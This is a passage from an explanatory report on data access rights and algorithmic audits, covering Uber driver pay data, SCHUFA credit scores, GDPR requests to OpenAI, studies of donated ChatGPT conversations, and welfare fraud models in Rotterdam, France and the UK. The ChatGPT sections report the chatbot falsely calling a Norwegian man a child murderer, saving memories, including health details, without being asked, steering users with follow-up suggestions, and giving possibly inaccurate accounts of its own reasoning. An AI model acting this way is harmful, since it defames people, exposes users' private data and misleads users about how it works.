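Drivers complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in a later year from more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day. They scored the predictions by R-squared, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average.

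A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. The researchers concluded that dynamic pricing had made drivers' experience a poor guide to pay. They added that drivers might learn the new patterns in time, since a model trained on trips from 2023 scored 0.89 on trips from 2024.

But the researchers also write that models trained on any data from before 2022 did poorly on 2023 and 2024, and several of their published scores contradict this. A model trained only on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024. If dynamic pricing had broken the old relationship between a trip and its pay, that model should have done poorly too. A score as bad as −54 can arise when a model relies on a variable whose meaning or scale later changes, and at least one of Uber's fields changed meaning in 2022. The researchers do not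 say whether the model with that score used this field. Predictability is therefore the weakest of the study's main results.

### How far the results apply

The 258 drivers are roughly a quarter of one per cent of Uber's UK drivers, who number about 100,000. The larger problem is that they volunteered, because people who sign up with a campaign group to get their data are more likely to have had trouble with Uber already. The volunteers were also fairly young, with 58% under 40, compared with 52% in an earlier study based on Uber's own records and 32% of London's licensed private hire drivers, a group that includes people who drive for other companies.

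The study therefore cannot establish that four in five British Uber drivers lost money. The group of 114 could even be biased in the other direction, because it excludes drivers who quit when their pay fell. The evidence that Uber took more than 50% of some fares is much stronger, since it comes from Uber's own records and a driver's reasons for volunteering cannot change what a passenger paid.

The study also does not isolate what caused the fall in hourly pay. Drivers at the session said that Uber had recruited thousands of new drivers, which would lengthen everyone's wait between trips and so lower hourly pay even if the pay for each trip stayed the same. Passenger demand and traffic also changed. The researchers attribute the new variation in Uber's cut directly to dynamic pricing, but not the changes in pay, waiting or predictability. Comparing cities that had switched to dynamic pricing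 with cities that had not might have helped to separate the causes, but Uber has not published the rollout dates.

### Why the trip records do not reveal the pricing rule

The files show what Uber's system charged and paid, but not its code, the factors it used or their weights, and different rules could produce the same records. The software might be programmed to take a higher percentage of expensive fares. Or it might calculate pay from time and distance and separately charge passengers as much as they are likely to accept. Uber's percentage would then also rise on expensive trips, even though nobody had programmed it to.

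The difference matters most for personalised pay. Drivers suspect that Uber learns the lowest amount each of them will accept. On an earnings call in February 2024, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, spoke of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Uber denies that it adjusts the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour.

Drivers who accept more jobs earn more, but the pooled files cannot easily show why. The software could be rewarding obedient drivers, or drivers in busy areas could be getting better offers and turning fewer down. A direct test needs the same trip offered to two drivers at the same moment, and such pairs will be rare among 258 volunteers spread over several years. Uber could look for them across its entire workforce, or give drivers the kind of explanation that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered in 2023.

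### When the company changes the file

In February 2022, the "original fare" column stopped matching what passengers paid, and the separate entries for commission disappeared. Uber was changing its terms at the time in response to the Supreme Court ruling, so that passengers paid Uber directly and drivers no longer paid a service fee. A year later, when dynamic pricing began, the column matched the passenger's fare again.

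The researchers noticed the change because they had checked the figures with drivers and passengers. Anyone who relied on the column's name would have miscalculated Uber's cut for a full year of data. The researchers left that year out, so they have no data on Uber's cut for the twelve months before dynamic pricing. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* dates variable commissions in the UK to 2022, which falls inside the gap, so the researchers cannot tell from the records when the cut began to vary. The change in terms is an ordinary explanation for the altered column, and nothing suggests that Uber wanted to obstruct an audit, but a company that designs its own records can unintentionally make them impossible to compare over time.

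OpenSCHUFA, an earlier project in Germany, had a similar problem. The Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and the non-profit AlgorithmWatch started it in 2018, hoping to reconstruct the secret scoring formula of the credit agency SCHUFA. They asked people to request their credit reports from SCHUFA and donate them. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018), people sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests, but only about 3,000 people donated the results.

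Much of that loss had practical causes. The reports came by post several weeks later, and people had to photograph and upload them. The organisers could not send reminders because they had not collected email addresses, in order to protect donors' privacy. CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019) describes how journalists then used text-recognition software to turn the photographs into data. Worker Info Exchange avoided this step by receiving the drivers' files itself.

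Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the Bavarian public broadcaster analysed about 2,800 SCHUFA reports. Elmer writes in *Algorithms in the Spotlight* that the scores favoured women, older people and those who moved house less often. The journalists also found that SCHUFA was using several versions of its score at once, which could rate the same person differently. Köppen (2020) reports in *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important* that SCHUFA held no more than three pieces of business information on almost a quarter of the people in the data.

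Nobody worked out the formula. SCHUFA pointed out that the sample covered only 0.0042% of the people in its files, according to bank und markt's *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018). The percentage is a weak objection by itself, since a random sample of 2,800 can describe a large population quite well, but this sample was not random. The organisers admitted that donors came mainly from certain social groups, and they had planned to recruit people from the missing ones. But once the GDPR, a law meant to strengthen access, took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA began to send less information, and its reports no longer included scores from several versions. The organisers could not use donations made after that, so their data collection ended.

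The Uber study also had more data per person. The average driver contributed about 5,800 trips, each with its own price, while a credit report contains a handful of scores. The researchers could therefore follow the same drivers through a change in the system.

Pooled scores alone also cannot show whether a score is accurate. The banking journal bank und markt argued that young men in Germany do have more trouble with debt, so a lower average score for them is not necessarily an error. Testing accuracy requires information on people's finances or on whether they later repaid. The privacy group noyb has begun such a project in Austria. Its *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* describes a plan to compare more than 28,000 scores from the credit agency CRIF with those people's actual finances.

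Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA replaced its scoring method in March 2026. The 2018 findings therefore describe an old system.

### Uber's reply and the lawsuit

Uber rejected the Oxford study. According to TaxiPoint, a spokesperson said, "We do not recognise the figures in this report," and added that British drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025. GPA's *[UK] Uber drivers’ earnings cut after changes to ‘dynamic pricing’ algorithm* also quotes Uber's assurance that every driver earns at least the national living wage. Neither reply addresses the main findings, because total earnings don't show hourly pay and a minimum wage guarantee depends on whether waiting counts as work.

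In April 2026 the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, called the study the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the country. By then WIE International, Worker Info Exchange's sister foundation, was preparing its collective action and had sent Uber a formal warning in November 2025. Litigation Finance Insider reports that the investment firm Innsworth Capital agreed to finance the case. The published data and code are more important now that the organisation that recruited the study's drivers is campaigning for compensation with a funder's backing.

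The foundation filed the claim in September 2026. Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports that it concerns about 241,000 drivers. Oxera, the foundation's consultancy, calculated that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, or £3.44 an hour in real terms. It estimated a loss of €7,500 a year since 2022 for affected Dutch drivers, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. These averages cover only affected drivers, so multiplying them by the whole workforce would probably overstate the loss.

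Uber denies the allegations and says the percentage it keeps from fares has remained "relatively flat". It has not said whether it means the average percentage across trips or its share of all the money passengers pay.

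## Access requests to the makers of chatbots

Uber stored each driver's trips under that driver's name, so it knew where to look when a request arrived. OpenAI stores ChatGPT users' conversations in much the same way. But it also trains its models on huge amounts of text about people who may never have used ChatGPT, and it has no file on each of them. People who send OpenAI an access request therefore tend to learn a lot about their account but very little about the model.

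### What users get back

Most users can download their chatbot conversations without writing to the company. ChatGPT has an export function in its settings, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have download tools for their own assistants. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020), a paper on using such files in research, explains that large companies usually comply with Articles 15 and 20 of the GDPR through such downloads. The companies can't stop users from passing the files to researchers.

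*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ChatGPT export contains the user's profile, prompts and uploaded files, ChatGPT's replies, the time of each message and the model that wrote each reply. The export also contains traces of "memory", the feature that carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. When ChatGPT saved a memory, it sent a note to an internal tool called "bio", and the export shows this note close to the message that triggered it.

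The download may not include everything a company holds about a user. According to noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, the Austrian Supreme Court ruled in December 2025 that Meta must disclose all its data on its users, along with the data's source, recipients and purpose. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, brought the case in 2014, and few users are likely to pursue a case for about 11 years.

### What OpenAI told people about its model

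In March 2023 Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for his biography and got one with the wrong title and date for one of his papers. He asked OpenAI to correct it and to send him everything it had about him, including data from outside his account. Gawronski (2023) describes OpenAI's replies in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, made on Olejnik's behalf. OpenAI offered him his chat history, billing information, IP address and similar account data. It said it could not change the false statement but could prevent ChatGPT from generating his name.

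Olejnik received no copy of any training text about him. OpenAI described its sources only as public ones, "such as the Internet", and third parties it had vetted. It also declined to explain the logic of the processing, arguing that "there is always human involvement" because a person writes every prompt. This is a weak argument, since someone who types a question about Olejnik does not review the answer. But OpenAI may have been right that it owed him no explanation, because a faulty biography is not in itself a decision with legal or similarly serious effects.

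Olejnik complained to the Polish data protection authority (UODO), which predicted in *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023) that the case would be difficult. In May 2025 its president expected a decision within weeks, according to Newman's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (2025). No decision appears to have become public since.

noyb filed a similar complaint in Austria in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure, who was Schrems himself, as he confirmed to Fortune (2024). ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to disclose what data it held. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI could not correct the date and could block it only by filtering out everything about him. A filter like this is a crude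 remedy, because it hides true information as well and could affect other people with the same name. noyb also complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the data, its sources or its recipients.

OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply in June 2024, after the Austrian authority had tried to broker a settlement. This reply still seemed incomplete, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The complaint moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment, and was still pending there in late 2025.

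The second noyb complaint, from March 2025, is about a much more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It got his home town and the number and sex of his children right. He told the BBC he was most scared that somebody could read this and believe it.

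noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) asks the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output, adjust the model and pay a fine. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb objects that the false information may still be inside the system, and that he cannot check because OpenAI does not comply with the right of access. By June 2025 the Irish regulator was leading this case too, according to noyb, whose annual report of October 2026 mentions the complaint but no outcome.

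### Looking for one person in a model

A company that has kept its training data can search it for a name. If Hanna Reid, the invented job applicant, asked OpenAI to do this, the search would return pages about everyone called Hanna Reid and miss any page that misspelled her name or called her only "the planner from Manchester". OpenAI would need to know more about her to pick out the right pages. The GDPR does not require a company to collect extra data just to identify someone, but Hanna could supply her address and former employers.

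noyb argues that OpenAI could at least record which sources it used. That seems reasonable, and a list of websites would let Hanna see whether her local newspaper was among them. It would not tell her what the model had learned from the newspaper.

The model itself is much harder to search. Training adjusts its billions of weights to make it better at predicting the next word, and each weight affects predictions on many subjects. The weights contain no entry for Hanna that an engineer could open, so the engineer has to question the model and interpret its answers.

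A correct answer may come from the training data, a web search, something the user said earlier or a good guess. Olejnik asked ChatGPT for his gender, and it correctly answered that he was male. When he asked how it knew, it described analysing photos and several biographical sources. The complaint presents this as the process behind the answer. But a chatbot's account of its own reasoning is also generated text and may be wrong. The answer could have been a guess based on his first name, Łukasz, which is a man's name.

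An engineer who can see the model's probabilities can run a better test by giving it the words "Hanna Reid, the planner from Manchester, was born on" and recording the probability it assigns to each of the 36,525 dates in the twentieth century. If her real birthday ranks first, the model has almost certainly learned it, since a blind guess would have a 1 in 36,525 chance of being right. If it ranks 9,000th, the model probably has not learned the date, although a different opening might still produce it.

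OpenAI could run this test for Schrems's date of birth, but not for everything the model has learned about him, because each test needs a question and a list of possible answers. An access request is supposed to work for people who don't know what a company holds about them, but nobody has a reliable way to make a model list everything it has learned about a person.

Invented facts are a separate problem. ChatGPT may have learned Holmen's home town from a web page, but probably no page said he had killed his sons. The model may have put his name into the pattern of a crime report. If so, there is no false record to find and erase, and noyb's worry that the murder claim is still stored somewhere in the system may be misplaced. OpenAI would have to change the model's tendency to write such stories, so noyb's request to adjust the model is more useful than its request to delete the output.

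### Whether a model contains personal data

The right of access covers a model's weights only if they contain personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about whether they do. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. It reasoned that the model breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships between them, so no record of an individual survives. On this view, people could exercise their rights over a chatbot's prompts and replies, but not over the model behind it.

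The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024. It adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data* (2024). In the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of the Board's view, models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and regulators must assess each one. Under the test described in Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract those data by querying it.

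The Board's approach is more convincing. A compressed file contains no readable sentences either, but nobody would say the letter inside it had disappeared. If a model reliably gives Hanna's real birthday when asked, it makes little difference to her whether the date is in a table or spread over a million weights.

The Hamburg view fits the practical difficulty better, since a right to search the weights is of limited use if nobody can do it. The Board's test also has little bearing on Holmen's case, because it concerns data that went into the model, which probably did not include the murders. His claim depends on the accuracy of what ChatGPT wrote, which he can challenge under either view.

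### The Italian fine and its annulment

The Italian authority, the Garante, went furthest against OpenAI. After a data breach in March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the main grounds were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been transparent enough with users. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach.

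A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, and the Garante later removed it from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court annulled the decision entirely on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judge decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment is normally in charge. OpenAI had no such establishment when the breach happened and later chose Ireland.

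PPC Land describes the fine as the only one a regulator had imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI system. Its annulment makes the Irish regulator more important, because that regulator has both noyb complaints and has not announced a decision on either. The annulment does not mean that OpenAI's training was lawful.

The Irish regulator has been more active on newer products. It announced on 4 December 2026 that several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but had promised not to. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) also discusses people who write to someone with such an agent and probably don't know that it can read their message. They would struggle to make an access request, because they have no account with the company and no reason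 to suspect that it has their words.

### What researchers found in donated conversations

The account data that companies do hand over have proved useful for studying how chatbots behave. Researchers pool files from many people, as with the Uber drivers. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them up to $12 each. The donors supplied 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, with 825,000 turns, each a prompt and its reply.

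Most of the donated conversations took place before anyone asked for them, so the donors had little reason to perform for researchers. By contrast, users of the chatbot behind WildChat, a well-known public collection, knew their conversations would be shared. WildChat's heavy users had much shorter conversations, averaging 2.6 turns compared with 6 in the donated files.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the conversations. The researchers checked its labels against human judgement on a sample of 50, and its accuracy ranged from 70% for topics to 83% for human-like language in ChatGPT's replies. The share of replies with human-like language rose from about 30% to about 60% after mid-2024, while the way users addressed ChatGPT changed little. The definition of human-like language is broad. It includes first-person pronouns, so a reply like "I can help with that" would count. But the definition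 was the same throughout, so its breadth cannot explain why the share doubled.

The researchers also looked at "steering", where ChatGPT ends a reply with a question or suggestion and the user follows it. The share of conversations with at least one such turn rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Longer conversations could explain part of the increase, as the study found that conversations in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion got longer. If users follow a suggestion in one turn out of ten, steering will appear in 19% of two-turn conversations and 47% of six-turn conversations. The share of turns in which users follow a suggestion would therefore be a better measure of change over time.

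*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the files of 80 of these donors to study ChatGPT's memory. The files contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 people, and the researchers traced each one to the message before it. Only 4% of those messages contained a word such as "remember" or "save", so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search will miss some requests, such as "from now on, call me Sam", but probably not enough to change the overall result.

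OpenAI's documentation says ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of the people in their study who had saved memories. They classed 28% of all memories as containing personal data, but this figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The GDPR's definition of personal data is also broader. It includes any information relating to an identifiable person, which would cover nearly every fact ChatGPT saves about a user under their account.

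The study's finding that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said also needs some care, because the figure measures how many of a memory's words appear in the user's history, which includes earlier memories that ChatGPT wrote. The overlap with the user's own messages in the same conversation is 63%. In a separate, more informative check, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

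*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) repeated part of this work on a larger sample from other countries. It analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and 7,051 memories. ChatGPT had saved 95% of the memories without an explicit request, which is good evidence that the first result was not limited to the 65 people in that sample.

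Their claims about health are weaker. They report that 41% of memories disclose health information, but the model that labelled the memories also gave 82% of them the lowest score, for no privacy risk, so more than half of the supposed health disclosures must have received that score. The mismatch may arise because the largest category consists of details such as age and occupation.

Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses and so increases the risk. They give worrying examples, including a memory about treatment for opioid addiction, with identifying details changed. But symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations and only 4% of those in memories, and the share of high-risk entries was 3.6% in both. ChatGPT evidently saved some very sensitive facts, but these numbers don't show that it favoured them.

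### Who donates and what the files leave out

All these donors came from websites where people do small tasks for money. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which leaves out anyone who tried ChatGPT and soon stopped. Of their donors, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. Someone who has told ChatGPT about an affair or a crime may well refuse to share their conversations for $5, or delete some of them first. The studies can therefore show that a behaviour occurs, and perhaps how it changed among regular users, but not how common it is among all ChatGPT users.

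Rare harms are even harder to find this way. If ChatGPT seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a random sample of 300 users would have a 3% chance of including someone who was harmed, and a sample of 1,057 about a 10% chance. A sample of volunteers could be even less likely to include one, because people in a crisis have more urgent things to do than answer surveys.

The files also limit what researchers can conclude about causes. An export identifies the model that wrote a reply, but researchers cannot rerun the conversation with a different model or see why OpenAI changed the system. Other researchers cannot easily check the results. Karnam and colleagues have published their code but keep the conversations private and plan to delete them within three years of finishing the research. They have good reason to, since donors often wrote about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

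These studies also depend on what OpenAI chooses to put in the export. Half of Karnam and colleagues' donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR gives most people no right of access, and Zaman and Hoque's donors also lived outside the EU. These donors could take part because OpenAI offers them the download too. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a form of memory it calls "dreaming", in which a background process combines information from many conversations. Such a memory may not come from any single message, so researchers could lose the link that let them check whether the user had asked for it.

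## Welfare fraud algorithms obtained under freedom of information laws

A group of journalists obtained a machine learning model from the Dutch city of Rotterdam, whereas the Uber drivers and ChatGPT users did not receive the software that had processed their data. Since 2017 the city had used the model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud.

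The journalists worked for Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes sending more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, almost all of which led to correspondence and appeals. The reporters wanted the source code, the trained model and its training data. Only Rotterdam gave them enough to run the model themselves.

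### How the reporters got Rotterdam's model

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city's first reply contained the code for training the model, a list of inputs with their relative importance, performance evaluations and the city's handbook for data scientists. It did not include the trained model, which is needed to calculate a person's score. The city agreed to release the model in autumn 2022, after about a year of sometimes contentious negotiations.

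It refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page with a chart for each input, showing how many people had each value. When the reporters opened the page's code, they found the real records used to draw the charts. An official had disclosed the data by accident. Each row described a person on welfare but contained no name, phone number or postcode.

Rotterdam confirmed the mistake and asked the reporters to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters decided to keep the records in a secure location until publication and then delete them. The records did not show whether the city had found fraud in each case, which later limited what the reporters could conclude.

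### Changing one trait at a time

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people by up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and then assigned a value. Training built the trees one after another, so that each corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The combined values gave a risk score between 0 and 1.

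The city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score and referred people in the top 10% for investigation. It investigated about 1,000 of them in an average year. Some only had to send in bank statements, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

Braun and colleagues ran two kinds of test. The simple one compared real groups in the training data, for example the share of women and the share of men above the high-risk threshold. If d = 1 means a high-risk score and G is the group, the model treats the groups equally when

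P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

A difference between men and women in this test may come from something else, such as age. The second test therefore held all other characteristics, C, constant:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

To test the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a woman in one and as a man in the other, left everything else unchanged, and scored both. They set the threshold so that 10% of people in the original dataset would be flagged. At that threshold, about 11.3% were flagged in the all-women copy and about 9% in the all-men copy, so being a woman made a person 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

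Language had a larger effect. People were 2.22 times as likely to cross the threshold when everyone's Dutch was entered as poor rather than good. Age was the most important input. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

The results for parents show why the reporters needed both tests. In the real data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from traits that parents tend to share, such as a past relationship, rather than from parenthood itself.

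The reporters also changed several traits at once, and a dataset in which everyone was a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high-risk scores as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man. Some of the people in these altered copies were implausible, such as a parent over 60 with a young child, and a model can produce odd scores for such cases. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data resembling the original and mostly got similar results.

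### What the missing fraud results concealed

These tests show how the model treated a trait, but not whether that treatment was justified. If people who struggle with Dutch make more mistakes on their forms, an accurate model would give them higher scores. To check this, the reporters needed to know which people in the data had broken the rules, but the city withheld that information on privacy grounds.

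They did find good reasons to distrust the model. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had assembled the data partly from anonymous tips and from investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so the model could have learned whom the city used to suspect. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative dataset would have had about 880. The model's most influential pattern, scoring young people harshly, was therefore based on very few of them.

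Even an accurate model might have been unlawful, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk based on their language is indirect discrimination by origin.

Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the model flagged certain groups too often. The city confirmed that nobody had used the script, but said that similar internal checks had found bias it could not remove. The city had changed the model's inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. By then, according to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, outside auditors had criticised the model because people could not find out whether it had flagged them.

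The city accepted the reporters' overall findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It said it had disclosed so much partly to learn from others. Although the public could see the retired model in full, the city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

### France: the weights without the data

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, scores more than 13 million households every month to decide which ones its local offices should check. La Quadrature du Net (2022), a digital rights group, requested the documents behind the score, including past versions of the model. CNAF refused to release the version in use, but the group obtained source code for older ones.

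That code contained the weights, and the French model is simple enough for them to be informative. It is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula that produced Hanna Reid's invented score of 41. Each trait has a coefficient, and e raised to that coefficient is the trait's odds ratio. If receiving a certain benefit had a coefficient of 0.69, its odds ratio would be about 2, so the benefit would double the odds of a large overpayment. A household with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. Doubling them gives 2 to 9, a risk of about 18%.

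In Rotterdam, the effect of a trait depended on all the other answers in a person's file, so the reporters had to run the model on thousands of records. In the French code, anyone can read a trait's effect from one number. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* lists low income, unemployment, minimum social benefits and life in a disadvantaged neighbourhood among the factors that raised a score. A disability allowance for adults also raised it, according to Solidaires' *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement republished by a trade union federation.

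Weights do not show how many people in each group end up with high scores. Because traits occur together, La Quadrature du Net would have needed data on actual households to work that out. In Rotterdam, for example, someone who saw only the small effect of parenthood itself would have badly underestimated how often the model flagged parents.

CNAF told reporters that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Its statisticians then compared households scoring in the top 5% with all households in its records in 2025. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing, reports that people on basic income support, housing aid and several family benefits were over-represented in the top 5% under both the 2018 model and its replacement.

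The group got this study without a formal request. CNAF had given it to its ethics committee, some of whose members belong to organisations that were suing the agency. They put it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, where 15 organisations had challenged the algorithm in October 2024.

CNAF told the court that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. La Quadrature du Net replied that the study covered every household in 2024, so sampling error could not explain the result. But the study looked at households with the top 5% of scores, while in 2021 the agency checked only about 1.9% of households because of their scores. The group considers it extremely unlikely that the pattern disappears among the households checked. The group is probably right, though only the agency can confirm it.

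CNAF and the claimants both accept that poor households are checked more often, so better data would not settle their disagreement about whether this is justified. CNAF acknowledges that its targeting reaches poorer households more often "by construction", because it looks for large overpayments. Households on income-based benefits have more to declare and so more chances to make a mistake. The claimants accept that a benefit calculation can legitimately use someone's family situation or poverty, but argue that using the same facts to single people out for checks is discrimination. A brief published by ANAS, an association of social workers, also argues that targeting single-parent families discriminates by sex.

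The filing contains unusually good evidence on whether the score counts as an automated decision under the *SCHUFA* ruling. CNAF says its inspectors decide whom to check, but according to minutes quoted in the filing, its ethics committee heard that inspectors check almost every file in the top 1% because their software lists files by score.

### The code France published in 2026

On 15 January 2026 CNAF put the source code of its new model online, the first time it had done so for a version in use. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) lists 17 inputs for the period before France introduced pre-filled income declarations and 11 for the period after. The agency left out nationality, gender, address and records of how people use its website.

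Anyone can now follow the calculation. The score covers 24 months and averages the results of two formulas, weighted by how many of those months fall before and after the change. In January 2026, most households had 14 months before the change and 10 after it. A hypothetical household that scored 0.30 on the first formula and 0.12 on the second would get (14 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.12) ÷ 24 = 0.225.

The documentation also shows that France trained its model on better data than Rotterdam did. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the agency used 12,000 randomly selected files, so past suspicions could not influence who was in the sample. But leaving out gender does not guarantee equal treatment. In November 2025 the ethics committee's working group (CNAF, 2025) discussed why single-parent families, most of which are headed by women, were over-represented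 among the new model's high scores.

CNAF's algorithm accounted for 46% of inspectors' in-person visits and interviews in 2024, which are the checks people are most likely to find intrusive. As CNAF stresses, the algorithm triggers less than 1% of the agency's 31.5 million yearly checks, but 92% of those checks are automatic comparisons with other agencies' data.

Five days after publishing the code, the agency filed a brief that still defended keeping the current version's code secret and did not mention the publication, according to La Quadrature du Net. By then ten more organisations had joined the case. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no judgment appears to be public.

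### What 51 British requests produced

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has released far less. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 requests about the department's fraud detection, sent since 2018 through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes requests and replies. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it did not hold the information for the other four.

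The replies included 44 internal documents, mostly data-sharing agreements, privacy impact assessments and governance papers. By combining them, the two Edinburgh researchers established that the department compares claims with other organisations' records and scores some claims with machine learning. At least one caseworker looks at each flagged claim. The department had one scoring model in regular use and had developed four more to detect undeclared partners, earnings, housing circumstances and savings.

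The model in regular use scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A first payment can take up to six weeks, so many new claimants ask for an advance to pay their bills. If the model gives a request a high score, a member of staff either approves the request or asks for more information. The department disclosed that its own staff had built the model from past claims, but it did not disclose the code, the inputs or the error rate.

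The most important document was a fairness analysis from February 2024. The department released a partly redacted version that August to someone who had asked for its AI strategy. In December, *The Guardian* reported that the analysis showed bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It was the only bias analysis among the documents released over seven years.

An analysis before the model's launch had found some bias towards older claimants. Britain's National Audit Office said this was to be expected because fraudsters often claim to be over 25 to get a higher payment. Even if that is correct, an honest 40-year-old may wait longer for an advance because other people lied about their age.

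Currie and Spring's collection leaves out requests made by email or letter, so it does not show everything the department has disclosed. The department carried out another fairness assessment in 2024, which Parliament had not received when a committee criticised the department in 2025.

### Why two-thirds false alarms can be good or bad

Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, obtained figures on another DWP algorithm, which selects housing benefit claims for review. Over three years, it flagged more than 200,000 people's legitimate claims as high risk, two-thirds of all the claims it flagged. The algorithm must therefore have flagged roughly 300,000 claims, of which about 100,000 were not legitimate.

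Whether the algorithm chose claims well depends on the base rate, here the share of all claims that are wrong. Suppose a department has 100,000 claims and its algorithm flags 3,000, of which 1,000 are wrong and 2,000 are legitimate. Two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, but the algorithm still does better than random selection if fewer than a third of all claims are wrong. The table compares the algorithm with choosing 3,000 claims at random.

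| Share of all claims that are wrong | Wrong claims found at random | Wrong claims found by the algorithm | Share of all wrong claims the algorithm finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 20% | 600 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 33.3% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3% |

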